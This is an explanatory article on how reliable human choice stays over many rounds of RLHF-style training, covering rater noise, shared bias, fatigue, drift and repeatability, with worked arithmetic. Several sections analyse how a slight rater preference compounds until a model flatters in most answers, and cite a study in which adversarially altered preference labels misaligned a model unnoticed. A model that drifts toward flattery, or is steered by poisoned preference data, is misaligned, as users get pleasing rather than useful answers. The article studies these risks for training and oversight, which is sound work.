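# Human choice among model-generated candidates: how reliable it stays over many rounds of alignment training

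## How models are trained by repeated human choice

Alignment training is the stage of AI development in which developers adjust a model's behaviour towards what people want from it. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of this training relies on people reading several answers to the same request and picking the one they prefer. Developers train the model on those picks, the changed model writes new answers, and people pick again. The best-known family of such methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks where most people can recognise a good result but nobody can write down a formula for it.

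The result then depends heavily on the people who choose. Random errors should cancel out over thousands of choices, but a bias that many people share will not. Because each retrained model generates the options for the next round of choices, a small bias could in principle grow. Researchers disagree about how often that happens in practice.

### One round, step by step

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." In the paper, one of the model's candidate answers wishes the user strength through their faith, and another says that healing takes time. Suppose the model also generates a third that lists ways to find a grief counsellor and a fourth that asks the user what happened.

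A rater is anyone whose choices are used in training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. The rater reads the four candidate answers and picks one, say the one that opens with a question. The developer collects many such choices over many requests and retrains the model to make answers like the chosen ones more likely. Given the same request, the retrained model might now open two of its four candidates with a question, and a rater chooses among those four. One pass through generating, choosing and retraining is a round.

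A rater can only choose from the candidates the model generates. Zhang and colleagues sampled candidates from 21 language models on everyday requests and found that, on average, only 15% of four-candidate sets contained at least one answer that leaned towards traditional values. A rater who would prefer such an answer, for example one about faith, may never be able to show that preference.

Commercial loops run for many rounds. Lambert (2025) counts 14 stages of data collection for Meta's language model Llama 2 in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In the standard loop described in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), the developer adds each round's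 choices to those from all earlier rounds, so a choice from the first round may still be shaping the model in the tenth.

### Three ways to train on a choice

The simplest way to use a choice is to discard the losing candidates and train the model to imitate the winner. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version of this that can happen without anyone planning it. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, the user asks for a larger copy of one, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures. A model later trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from those users' choices, even though the dataset doesn't show which pictures each one was chosen over.

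Keeping the rejected candidates gives the developer more training data from each choice. When a person picks one of four candidates, the choice produces three preference pairs, each with the chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

The classic RLHF recipe puts a reward model between the human choices and the language model. The reward model takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number. The developer trains it on preference pairs until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, then uses it to score new answers that no person has read. The developer can use those scores for reinforcement learning, which shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, or for rejection sampling, in which the language model writes a batch of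 answers to each request (10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert) and is then trained on the highest-scoring ones.

These routes differ in how widely a bad choice affects training. A single careless choice adds one poor example to thousands of others. If many raters prefer long answers, that preference affects training by any route, but it spreads furthest with a reward model because it then influences the score of every answer, including the great majority that no rater saw.

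Working systems combine these methods. Nie and colleagues paid annotators to compare pairs of answers, fitted reward models to the comparisons, and combined rejection sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning. They also logged what ordinary users did, such as whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes, but gave these signals a secondary role because they stayed noisy after extensive filtering. Self-refinement training is the general term for training a model over several rounds on its own selected or ranked outputs. Developers can mix in reference data from outside the loop, such as human-written text.

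### The Luce choice rule

Any theory of these loops needs a formula for how people choose, and the usual one is the Luce choice rule. Give each candidate a number, r, for its value to the rater. With K candidates on the screen, the chance that the rater picks candidate k is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

Suppose the four answers about loss have values of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 1, which add up to 6.37. The rater therefore picks the best answer about 43% of the time, the second-best 26%, and each of the other two 16%.

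With only two candidates the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here the best answer beats the runner-up 62% of the time. Developers usually train reward models by using this formula in reverse, starting with the choices and looking for the scores that would make them most probable.

In the example, the rater passes over the best answer more than half the time, but the ranking still comes out right over enough choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes a sharpness setting that multiplies every value. At a setting of 4, the best of the four answers wins 85% of the time. The rule depends only on differences in value, so adding 1 to all four values changes none of the percentages. Choices among candidates therefore cannot by themselves show whether the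 whole set has got better or worse.

A stronger assumption is that each candidate has a stable value to the rater, which doesn't change between the first comparison and the two-hundredth, from one month to the next, or with whichever other candidates are shown. Removing the two weakest answers, for example, would leave the odds between the top two at 1.65 to 1. Ferbach and colleagues rely on a fixed value of this kind when they prove that repeated choosing raises the average reward. Wei and colleagues point out that theoretical work has largely kept preferences fixed, and they instead let preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. Lambert raises the more practical concern that reward modelling treats a rater's successive choices as independent, although judging many examples in a row may itself shift what the rater prefers.

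### Two older fields

People guided computer programs by choosing among their outputs long before anyone trained a chatbot this way. Evolutionary computation keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them with a formula, and recombines and mutates the best to produce the next generation. In interactive evolutionary computation (IEC), a person's judgment replaces the formula. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, traces the field to Richard Dawkins's 1986 biomorphs, branching figures whose "genes" set the number and angles of their branches. Dawkins selected figures and the program mutated them, and after repeated selection, insect-like forms appeared. A later program, SBART, shows 20 abstract images per generation. The user marks favourites and the program breeds 20 more from them, until the user is satisfied.

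People have used interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) for practical jobs such as fitting hearing aids. In one test that Takagi describes, people adjusted the lighting on a computer-drawn figure. IEC helped those with little or no design experience but made no significant difference to experienced designers. Amateurs could tell good lighting from bad without having the skill to produce it, and language models are trained on human choices for much the same reason. Human fatigue is a persistent problem in the field and keeps most searches short. Takagi (2018), in *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, contrasts the human judge with "a tireless computer". *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026), a paper on evolving simulated creatures, still calls evaluator fatigue a major bottleneck and replaces the person with an AI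 model that can judge images.

Recommender systems, which suggest songs, films or products, learn from the choices of millions of users on large platforms. These users choose mostly from what the system shows them, so its suggestions influence the choices it is later trained on. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) call this cycle a feedback loop in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. They simulated it using Amazon purchase records and Last.fm listening histories. When they held users' reliance on recommendations constant, the variety of what each person consumed fell over time under every recommendation method they tried.

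In an earlier simulation, reported in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) modelled communities of 100 users and retrained the recommender on choices that its own previous suggestions had influenced. Users came to behave more alike without being better served. The model held each user's tastes fixed, so choices can converge even when preferences do not change. Anyone auditing such a loop should therefore be cautious about treating a change in choices as a change in taste.

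### What carries over to language models

All three settings share the basic cycle and the Luce rule, a version of which Barlacchi and colleagues use for the choices their simulated users make unaided. The settings differ in who chooses and how much they choose. Zhang and colleagues give figures for three public datasets of choices between language-model answers: Anthropic's HH, PRISM, and their own Community Alignment.

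| | IEC | Recommender systems | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing | Usually one | The whole user base | 115 in HH, 1,500 in PRISM, 3,603 in Community Alignment |
| Choices per person | About 20 candidates to judge per generation, for one session | Open-ended, for as long as the person uses the service | Median of 19 in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment; an average of about 1,470 in HH |
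| Learned model of people's preferences | Usually none | Yes, it ranks what to show | Often, as a reward model |
| Is the chooser also the user? | Yes | Yes | Seldom for paid annotators; yes when users' own choices go into training |

In IEC, one tired person can spoil a whole search because there are no other people's choices to average with theirs. One tired rater among 3,603 matters much less, unless the others tire in the same way. But a large dataset can still come from few people. HH has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 people, so their average workload was closer to an IEC user's than to a Community Alignment rater's.

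The last row of the table shows a difference between users and paid annotators. An IEC user knows what they are after and stops on finding it, and a listener who picks a dull song has to hear it. Paid annotators work from written guidelines and never use the answer they choose. Lambert asks whether they apply the guidelines or their own values, and leaves the question open. They may also see little of any one model, because a typical data contract might last six weeks. Arguments that a system gradually reshapes its users' tastes therefore apply more directly to everyday users than to paid annotators.

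### Noise, shared bias and three suspected weaknesses

Noise is error with no consistent direction, such as a misread sentence or a slip of the mouse, and it shrinks when developers average many choices. Shared bias is error in the same direction across choices or raters, so averaging does not remove it. Suppose answer B is more useful than answer A by 0.2 on the Luce scale, but A is longer. If length adds 0.4 to A's apparent value for every rater, A wins 55% of the comparisons. Collecting more choices then makes the wrong answer look more certain, because A is ahead roughly four times in five after 100 choices and almost always after 1,000.

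Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" compared with labels produced by AI models. The same book still lists several biases common in preference data, including a taste for long answers, certain formatting and flattery. To address such biases, Nie and colleagues filtered their answer pairs by differences in length and in the number of emojis. Raters can also disagree without either making an error, as when one prefers an answer about faith and another prefers a secular one. Treating that disagreement as noise discards information.

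Three weaknesses come up repeatedly in discussions of human choice over many rounds. Evaluator fatigue is a change in the quality or pattern of a rater's choices after long or repeated judging. Tired raters may click at random, which adds noise, or all fall back on the same shortcut, such as choosing the longest answer, which adds shared bias. Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen value or example on a later judgment. When every rater sees the same example first, they err in the same direction. Preference drift is any lasting change over rounds in what raters favour. It can result from exposure to the model's own style, new guidelines or a new group of raters.

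Much of the case that these weaknesses damage language-model training rests on inference from other fields. The fatigue argument relies on IEC, where one person does all the judging, and the argument about loops relies on simulated shoppers and listeners. Wei and colleagues support their model of drift with studies of people who write with AI assistants. Some of them shifted their opinions after using a biased assistant, but they were not raters in a training loop. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) is unusual in explicitly connecting these weaknesses to RLHF. It describes calibration problems and inconsistencies when people judge options in sequence, and extends to RLHF its central point that measuring preferences is first a problem of interface design. This is a reason to look for the same faults in RLHF, but it does not show that they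 occur there.

There is little direct evidence from long-running training loops, but the best-documented case is fairly encouraging. Nie and colleagues released eight versions to the public, and seven raised user engagement over the baseline in week-long controlled tests. However, the loop was designed to raise engagement, and the questions annotators answered changed along the way, so the result is weak evidence about whether their judgment held steady. Lambert still lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question.

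## Working out how much error the loop can tolerate

How much harm a biased or careless choice does over many rounds depends on how training uses that choice in each round. Unlike the model from Wei and colleagues, the calculation below keeps raters' preferences fixed. It uses the simplest training method, which is to imitate the candidates that raters choose.

### What one round does

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model produces answer $x$ in round $t$. The model writes K candidates independently, and the rater picks one by the Luce rule. Answer $x$ can appear in any of the K positions, with probability $p_t(x)$ in each, and its chance of then winning depends on the K−1 opponents $x_1, \dots, x_{K-1}$. Averaging over all possible opponents gives the share of winners that are $x$. Ferbach and colleagues assume that retraining copies the winners perfectly, so this share is also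 the probability of $x$ in the next round:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\cdot H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_{K-1})}}\right]$$

H is K times the answer's average chance of winning. An answer that wins one time in K has an H of 1 and stays equally common. With two candidates, an answer that wins 60% of its comparisons has an H of 1.2 and becomes 20% more common. H never exceeds K, so even an answer that always wins can at most double in a round of two-way choices. H also shrinks towards 1 as a good answer spreads, because the answer increasingly competes against copies of itself.

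From this formula Ferbach and colleagues prove that average reward rises from round to round. They measure reward as $e^r$, and the gain has a guaranteed minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest value the original model can reach. The gain is proportional to the variance of the reward because choosing only has an effect when the candidates differ. Choosing also uses up the variance. After enough rounds none is left, and every answer the model gives has the value $r_*$. The loop makes the original model's best answers more common, but in this theory it never produces a better one. Answers that tie for the top keep their original proportions relative to one another.

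With a very large number of candidates, each round simply multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, so after $t$ rounds $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model, and its ideal result is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The two formulas match when $\beta = 1/t$. Twenty rounds of picking winners are therefore equivalent to one run of RLHF with $\beta = 0.05$, and forty rounds to one with $\beta = 0.025$. A developer sets $\beta$ in RLHF, but here the effective penalty weakens with every round even if nobody intends it to.

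Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks. They started with an image generator trained on 50,000 of the photographs. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and 2,500 were selected for retraining by simulated Luce-rule choices, with an image classifier standing in for the rater. In one run, an image's value depended on the probability the classifier assigned to it being a plane, and within ten rounds the generator had collapsed to planes. That preference was extreme by human standards. Values ran from 0 to 5, so in a direct comparison a clear plane would beat a clear non-plane more than 99% of the time.

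A second run is more worrying for anyone who relies on human choice. An image's value now depended on the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whichever class that was. This rule favours no class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew increasingly uneven. Human raters could plausibly cause the same thing by rewarding fluent writing, if a model writes more fluently on some subjects than others.

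### A 55% preference over 20 rounds

Few human preferences are as one-sided as the one in the plane experiment, so a weak preference is a more useful example. Suppose a model's answers are initially half flattering and half plain, and both kinds are equally useful. Raters see two answers at a time. When one is flattering and the other plain, they pick the flattering one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 on the Luce scale.

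In the first round a quarter of the pairs are flattering on both sides and half are mixed. The flattering share of the winners is therefore 25% plus 55% of 50%, or 52.5%. In general, a share of q becomes

$$q + 0.1\,q(1-q)$$

The term q(1−q) is largest when the two kinds are equally common and shrinks as one becomes more common, which is the theorem's variance effect on a small scale.

The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of flattering to plain answers, are easier to track because they rise by about 0.1 a round, almost regardless of the current mix. They start at 0. After 10 rounds the flattering share is about 73%. After 20 rounds the log-odds are about 2 and the share is about 88%, although the two kinds of answer are still equally useful and no single round has moved the share by more than 2.5 percentage points.

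A bias of this size is not hard to find if someone looks for it. With about 400 mixed pairs, a 55% result is two standard errors from an even split. A 51% preference needs about 10,000 pairs to stand out as clearly, but it still raises the flattering share to 60% after 20 rounds and 88% after 100.

The speed also depends on how the developer collects and uses the choices. With four candidates instead of two, the same 0.2 gap raises the log-odds by about 0.15 a round, and the flattering share reaches 95% after 20 rounds. With a very large number of candidates, it reaches 98%. Showing people more candidates gets more information from each choice, but it also amplifies any bias they share. If the developer trains on the winners from every round so far, in equal amounts, the old winners dilute the new ones and slow the growth, so the share after 20 rounds is only about 59%.

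With a reward model, the share can reach 88% much sooner. Once the reward model has learned the 0.2 gap, RLHF with a penalty of 0.1 raises the log-odds by 0.2/0.1, or 2, in a single run. If the developer always measures the penalty from the original model, the share stays near 88% in later rounds. If the developer measures it from the latest model instead, every round adds another 2 to the log-odds, and the share is 98% after two rounds.

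### Random errors slow the loop and shared bias steers it

Now add mistakes. Suppose that in a fraction e of mixed pairs the rater ends up choosing the opposite of what they would otherwise have chosen. The flattering answer then wins

$$0.55(1-e) + 0.45e = 0.5 + 0.05(1-2e)$$

of the time. The errors multiply the original push by (1−2e), as the table shows. The error rate is a free number here, and finding the real one means showing raters the same pairs again.

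| Choices reversed by error | Mixed pairs won by the flattering answer | Flattering share after 20 rounds | Rounds needed to reach 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 88% | 20 |
| 10% | 54% | 83% | 25 |
| 20% | 53% | 77% | 33 |
| 30% | 52% | 69% | 50 |
| 40% | 51% | 60% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Never |

Even if raters pick the candidate they like less three times in ten, the loop still moves in the same direction but takes two and a half times as long. The slowdown is the same for every preference, so noise delays the spread of better answers as much as the spread of flattery. For a developer, this mostly means paying for more rounds.

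Errors in a consistent direction have a larger effect than random ones. Suppose raters have no preference and choose at random, except that in one mixed pair out of ten they automatically pick the flattering answer. That habit alone produces the 55% preference. Random reversals at the same 10% rate would only lower an existing 55% preference to 54%.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) altered the preference labels on 20% of pairs in a CIFAR-10 loop, either at random or with an algorithm that chose changes to mislead the model. They concluded that deliberate tampering can systematically misalign the model. Image quality did not fall much during retraining, so a developer who checked only image quality could have missed the misalignment.

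Disagreement between raters doesn't protect against this, because the loop responds only to the average. If half the raters pick the flattering answer 80% of the time and the other half pick it 30% of the time, the average is again 55%. After 20 rounds the model flatters in 88% of its answers, even though half of its raters prefer plain ones by more than two to one. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extended Ferbach and colleagues' model to raters with differing and noisy preferences, and found that the loop still settles if the developer mixes in reference data. This is only modestly reassuring, because a loop can settle on a result that half its raters dislike.

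### When chance matters

This arithmetic assumes that each round includes enough choices for luck to average out. With few choices, luck alone can change the model. For example, raters may not care whether an answer uses British or American spelling. If the model starts with half of each and the developer retrains it on only 20 winners, the share of each spelling among those winners will typically differ from half by about 11 percentage points. The next model starts from that split, and nothing moves it back toward half.

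One way to measure variety is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ in the trait. With n winners a round, this chance shrinks on average by a factor of (1−1/n) each round. Ten rounds therefore remove 40% of the variety with 20 winners a round (1 − 0.95^10), but only 0.05% with 20,000. Population geneticists use the same formula for genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in small populations. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, equally good answers keep their proportions only because the theory assumes unlimited samples.

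Chance can also hide a real preference. In the flattery example, raters' preference moves the share by 2.5 points in the first round. With 20 choices, chance typically moves it more than four times as far. The two effects are equal at 400 choices, and at 20,000 the effect of chance is only a seventh as large as that of preference. Chance is therefore a serious problem only in a small loop, at least for traits that come up in most answers.

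Even a large round may include few choices about a particular subject, though. A round of 20,000 choices spread over thousands of subjects may contain only 20 about bereavement, and how the model answers grieving users could then depend partly on luck. The loss would probably be less severe than the formula implies, since a language model applies what it learns about one subject to others.

The number of people matters as well as the number of choices. Suppose the wider population picks flattering and plain answers equally often on average, but individuals' rates of picking the flattering one have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A panel of 115 people, the number behind Anthropic's HH dataset, would typically differ from the even split by about 0.9 points. If the developer keeps the same panel for every round, that sampling error becomes a bias shared by all the rounds, and collecting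 more choices from each person won't remove it. Recruiting a new panel for each round would make the error vary randomly between rounds.

### Does the evidence for robustness cover bias?

IEC researchers have long been fairly unconcerned about inconsistent human judges. Takagi reports that evolutionary search is robust to noise, including fluctuations in people's scores, and cites simulations based on fluctuations measured in a real person. The main reason, which Takagi had given earlier, is that users can't distinguish very similar designs, so the search only has to reach the right area rather than an exact point.

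*Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation* (Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki, 1996) describes one of these simulations. One person scored three sets of 20 faces five times each, in shuffled order. The researchers then added random fluctuations to the scores in a simulated search, basing their size on the spread of the person's five scores for each face. They mainly wanted to find out whether users could score on a coarse scale, with between 3 and 15 levels, instead of a nearly continuous one. The coarse scale made almost no difference over the first 10 to 20 generations. The progress of the coarse and fine versions correlated at 0.99 or higher, with or without the added fluctuations.

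This agrees with the table of error rates, in which moderate random error adds some time and has little other effect. But it is weak evidence for a general claim about human choice. The fluctuation came from a single person, and the correlations compare coarse scores with fine ones, so they don't directly measure how much the fluctuation slowed the search. The search was also short, and Takagi says the extra noise from coarse scales becomes a significant problem once a search runs for several tens or hundreds of generations, well beyond the 10 or 20 that people normally tolerate.

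More importantly, the simulation included no shared bias. Such a bias is hard to define in IEC because the judge is also the user. But when raters choose on behalf of other people, a bias they share can move the model away from what its users need.

Ferbach and colleagues' theorem makes a stronger case for robustness than the IEC simulations do, because it covers any number of rounds and holds even if raters pick the best candidate less than half the time. But while it shows that the loop can tolerate noise in raters' choices, it offers no protection against a bias they share. "Reward" in the theorem means whatever the raters' choices favour, which includes flattery in the flattery example, so average reward still rises in every round.

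### How much reference data helps

Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing reference data into every round keeps average reward above its starting level by at least a fixed amount, so the choices still do some good. The reference data can be real data or outputs saved from the original model. They also prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data, however many rounds it goes through, if chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates per choice. More than half of the data must therefore be reference data when there are two candidates, and more than three-quarters when there are four.

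In the CIFAR-10 run that rewarded the classifier's confidence, one training mixture was two-thirds real photographs and one-third chosen images. With this mixture, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and average reward rose for a while before levelling off.

The distance guarantee is loose. With one-third chosen data and two candidates per choice, it only says that no answer can become more than twice as common as it was, which would allow the flattering share to go from 50% to 100%. Working through the example directly gives a much better picture. If half of the reference answers are flattering, the model's flattering share eventually settles at these levels:

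| Reference data in each round | Flattering share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 67% | 51% |

Even a small amount of reference data stops a weak bias from compounding indefinitely. It also replaces some of the variety that small samples lose by chance. But it limits good changes as well as bad ones. If raters prefer more accurate answers 55% of the time, and half of the training data is reference data with an even mix, the share of more accurate answers also stalls at 52%. Reference data also has its own biases. If 70% of the human-written answers are flattering, they will pull the model's share of flattering answers towards 70%, whatever the raters choose.

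### When models train on each other's outputs

So far the model has learned only from its own outputs and a fixed set of reference data. But developers often train one model on another model's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) investigated whether more human-chosen data still helps in that case.

The researchers trained two image generators, each starting from 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. One model's simulated raters preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool ones. In each round, each model trained on 4,000 real images and 4,000 chosen ones. The researchers then added 2,000 chosen images a round to the warm model's training, which raised its chosen share from 50% to 60%. They repeated this in six settings that differed in how much of its generated data each model took from the other, and compared the results at about round 54, when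 the models had stopped changing.

When the warm model took no more than 30% of its generated data from the cool model, the extra human-chosen images improved its score with its own raters. In a setting where it took a larger share, these images lowered its score, because much of the added data reflected the other raters' taste. When each model depended heavily on the other, both scored low and the extra images made little difference.

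The flattery example behaves similarly. Suppose a second model has raters who prefer plain answers 55% of the time, and each model takes 10% of its winners from the other. The first model's flattering share then settles at about 60%, whereas on its own it would have approached 100%. This exchange usefully limits flattery, but it would limit accuracy just as much if the two groups of raters disagreed about accuracy.

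Zhang, Wei and Zhang argue that adding human-chosen data can do harm even when the choices favour the quality the raters value. In their worked example, a model that writes captions and a model that draws images learn from each other. Adding human-chosen captions raises the caption model by 1 on the quality its raters value and lowers it by 1 on something else. After the image model's influence feeds back, the net effect on the valued quality is −0.5. But with their numbers, repeated retraining would overshoot by more each time and never settle at that result. Their separate 100-round simulation is better evidence. In it, adding chosen data for one model raised the other model's score when the link between them was weak and lowered it when the link was strong.

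Zhang, Wei and Zhang describe their experiments as stress tests. With such single-minded raters, some of the images came out almost entirely in one colour. The results therefore show that more human choice can make a model worse, but not how often this happens to commercial models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang also prove that two linked models will stabilise if both train on enough real data, but they acknowledge that the proof's conditions are hard to check for modern neural networks.

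Their test on language models suggests that such effects could be easy to overlook if models are tested only on their original tasks. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, one to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts. Each copy trained only on the other's kind of text, with no real data. Each model's scores barely changed on its own task but rose on the other kind of text.

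## Measuring repeatability and fatigue

A developer can estimate how often raters choose by mistake by showing them some pairs twice and counting how often they pick the same answer. Recording the time of each choice also lets the developer check whether raters judge worse after an hour than after five minutes.

### Showing raters the same pair twice

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability with a design that would also suit preference data. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. Each person rated three pairs a second time, with the answers swapped and at least 12 other items in between. Over the 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point.

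When a pair is repeated to check a rater's consistency, the two candidates should swap sides. A rater who always clicks on the left looks perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but picks a different candidate after a swap. Showing other items before the repeat makes the first answer harder to remember. Repeats should also look like any other pair, since people who notice a test may take more care over it.

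*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how language models should use what they remember about a user, reported a less reassuring result from a test closer to RLHF. Ten people returned after three days and chose again between pairs of answers they had already compared, without seeing their earlier choices. In 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time, while chance would give about 50%. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a preference to a tie rather than to the other answer.

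In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had two researchers label 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One researcher repeated the original label 76% of the time and the other 84%. In a later set, both did so 80% of the time. They agreed with each other less often, 73.6% of the time in the main set and 68.8% in the later one.

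These percentages overstate how well the two researchers agreed, because both found most uses legitimate and would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' kappa was only 0.18 in the main set, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. Preference pairs are easier to interpret because chance agreement is close to 50% if the developer places answers on the left or right at random.

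### From self-agreement to an error rate

Suppose a rater has a settled favourite in every pair but picks the other answer by mistake with probability e, independently each time. The two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of self-agreement, s, is

$$s = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

With 80% self-agreement, the square root is 0.775 and the error rate is about 11%. If three such raters share the same favourite, their majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip, which happens with probability

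$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 3.5\%$$

In the flattery example, random errors multiplied the push of raters' preferences by (1−2e), which equals √(2s−1). A developer can therefore use measured self-agreement to calculate how much these errors slow the loop. The last column of the table assumes one rater per pair.

| Self-agreement | Error per choice | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong | Rounds needed to match 20 error-free rounds |
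|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 22 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 26 |
| 68% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 33 |
| 60% | 28% | 19% | 13% | 45 |

If all the inconsistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were random error, it would make the training loop about two-thirds longer without changing its final result.

Self-agreement also helps to separate carelessness from real differences of opinion when raters disagree with each other. If raters agree with themselves 80% of the time and all have the same favourites, they should also agree with each other 80% of the time. If they agree with each other only 70% of the time, any two raters have different favourites in about one in six pairs of candidates, and more careful work will not remove that disagreement.

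A model can match individual raters more often than they match each other, although researchers sometimes treat agreement between raters as a ceiling on what a model can learn from them. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for models trained on these labels. But if the experts preferred the same report in each pair and made independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 17% of the time. A model that always chose the preferred report would then match an individual expert's choices about 83% of the time.

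Recommender researchers have used repeat star ratings since at least *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009), which studied the noise in what users report. If a user's two ratings of a film contain independent errors of the same size, the average squared difference between them is twice the squared error of a single rating. When the two ratings typically differ by one star, no algorithm can predict a single rating with a typical error below about 0.7 stars. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study of users of a commercial film site, calls this kind of limit the "magic barrier".

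Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) also asked users to rate items again and used the new ratings to clean the data, which made recommendations significantly more accurate. Asking for every rating twice would be impractical, so they also measured the gains from repeating only some. In a training loop, a developer who only wants to measure noise needs fairly few repeats. At 80% self-agreement, 400 repeated pairs give a margin of error of about 4 points. Forty give about 13 points, which is enough to catch a rater who clicks at random but not to rank competent ones. In a further set of labels from Zamaraeva and colleagues, one researcher gave the same answer on all ten hidden repeats. Someone with a true self-agreement rate of 80% would do that about one time in nine.

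### Where the conversion goes wrong

Memory makes raters look more consistent than they are. If people remember one answer in five and repeat it, a true self-agreement of 75% appears as 80%, and the formula gives an error rate of 11% when the true rate is 15%. A longer gap between the two ratings weakens memory, but it also gives tastes time to change, and the formula counts a real change of mind as a mistake.

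The formula also assumes that every pair is equally easy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people were much less consistent on pairs where they had first called one answer only "slightly better", and dropped those pairs from its tests of models. Differences in difficulty can make the formula's results badly wrong. Suppose raters never err on 60% of pairs and choose at random on the other 40%. Self-agreement is again 80%, but 20% of choices are now wrong, and a majority of three is wrong just as often because three random choices are no better than one.

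Mistakes on close pairs do little harm if the two answers really are almost equally good. But a rater's slight preference for length or flattery can also decide these choices. Close pairs should become more common in later rounds, as training makes the candidates more alike, so self-agreement can fall even though the raters are as careful as ever. To compare raters fairly across rounds, a developer can group the repeated pairs by difficulty, for instance by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers.

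Most importantly, repeatability does not measure shared bias. Someone who always picks the longer answer has perfect self-agreement. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters of public preference data favour answers containing "rather than", although readers grow tired of the phrase when a text is full of it. A rater could make that choice every time. Majority voting can strengthen a shared bias. If three raters independently pick the flattering answer 55% of the time, their majority picks it 57.5% of the time. Over 20 rounds of the earlier example, majority voting would raise the share of flattering answers from 50% to 95%, compared with 88% for single raters.

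### How much judging one person can do

The longest record of people judging a program's output over many rounds comes from interactive evolutionary computation. Takagi puts the normal maximum at 10 or 20 generations. With about 20 candidates in each, that is 200 to 400 judgments. Fatigue limits the number of generations, and screen size limits how many images a person can compare at once. Memory limits how many sounds or films a person can compare, because they have to be taken in one after another.

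*Active Interactive Genetic Algorithms for Reducing...*, a University of Illinois notice for an invention that combats user fatigue, says that even moderately sized problems may need thousands of evaluations. Some of these compare rather similar solutions, which can frustrate users and make their judgments inconsistent. A successful search probably makes this worse, because its candidates grow more alike as the user tires. Much research in the field has therefore tried to predict users' scores to reduce their work.

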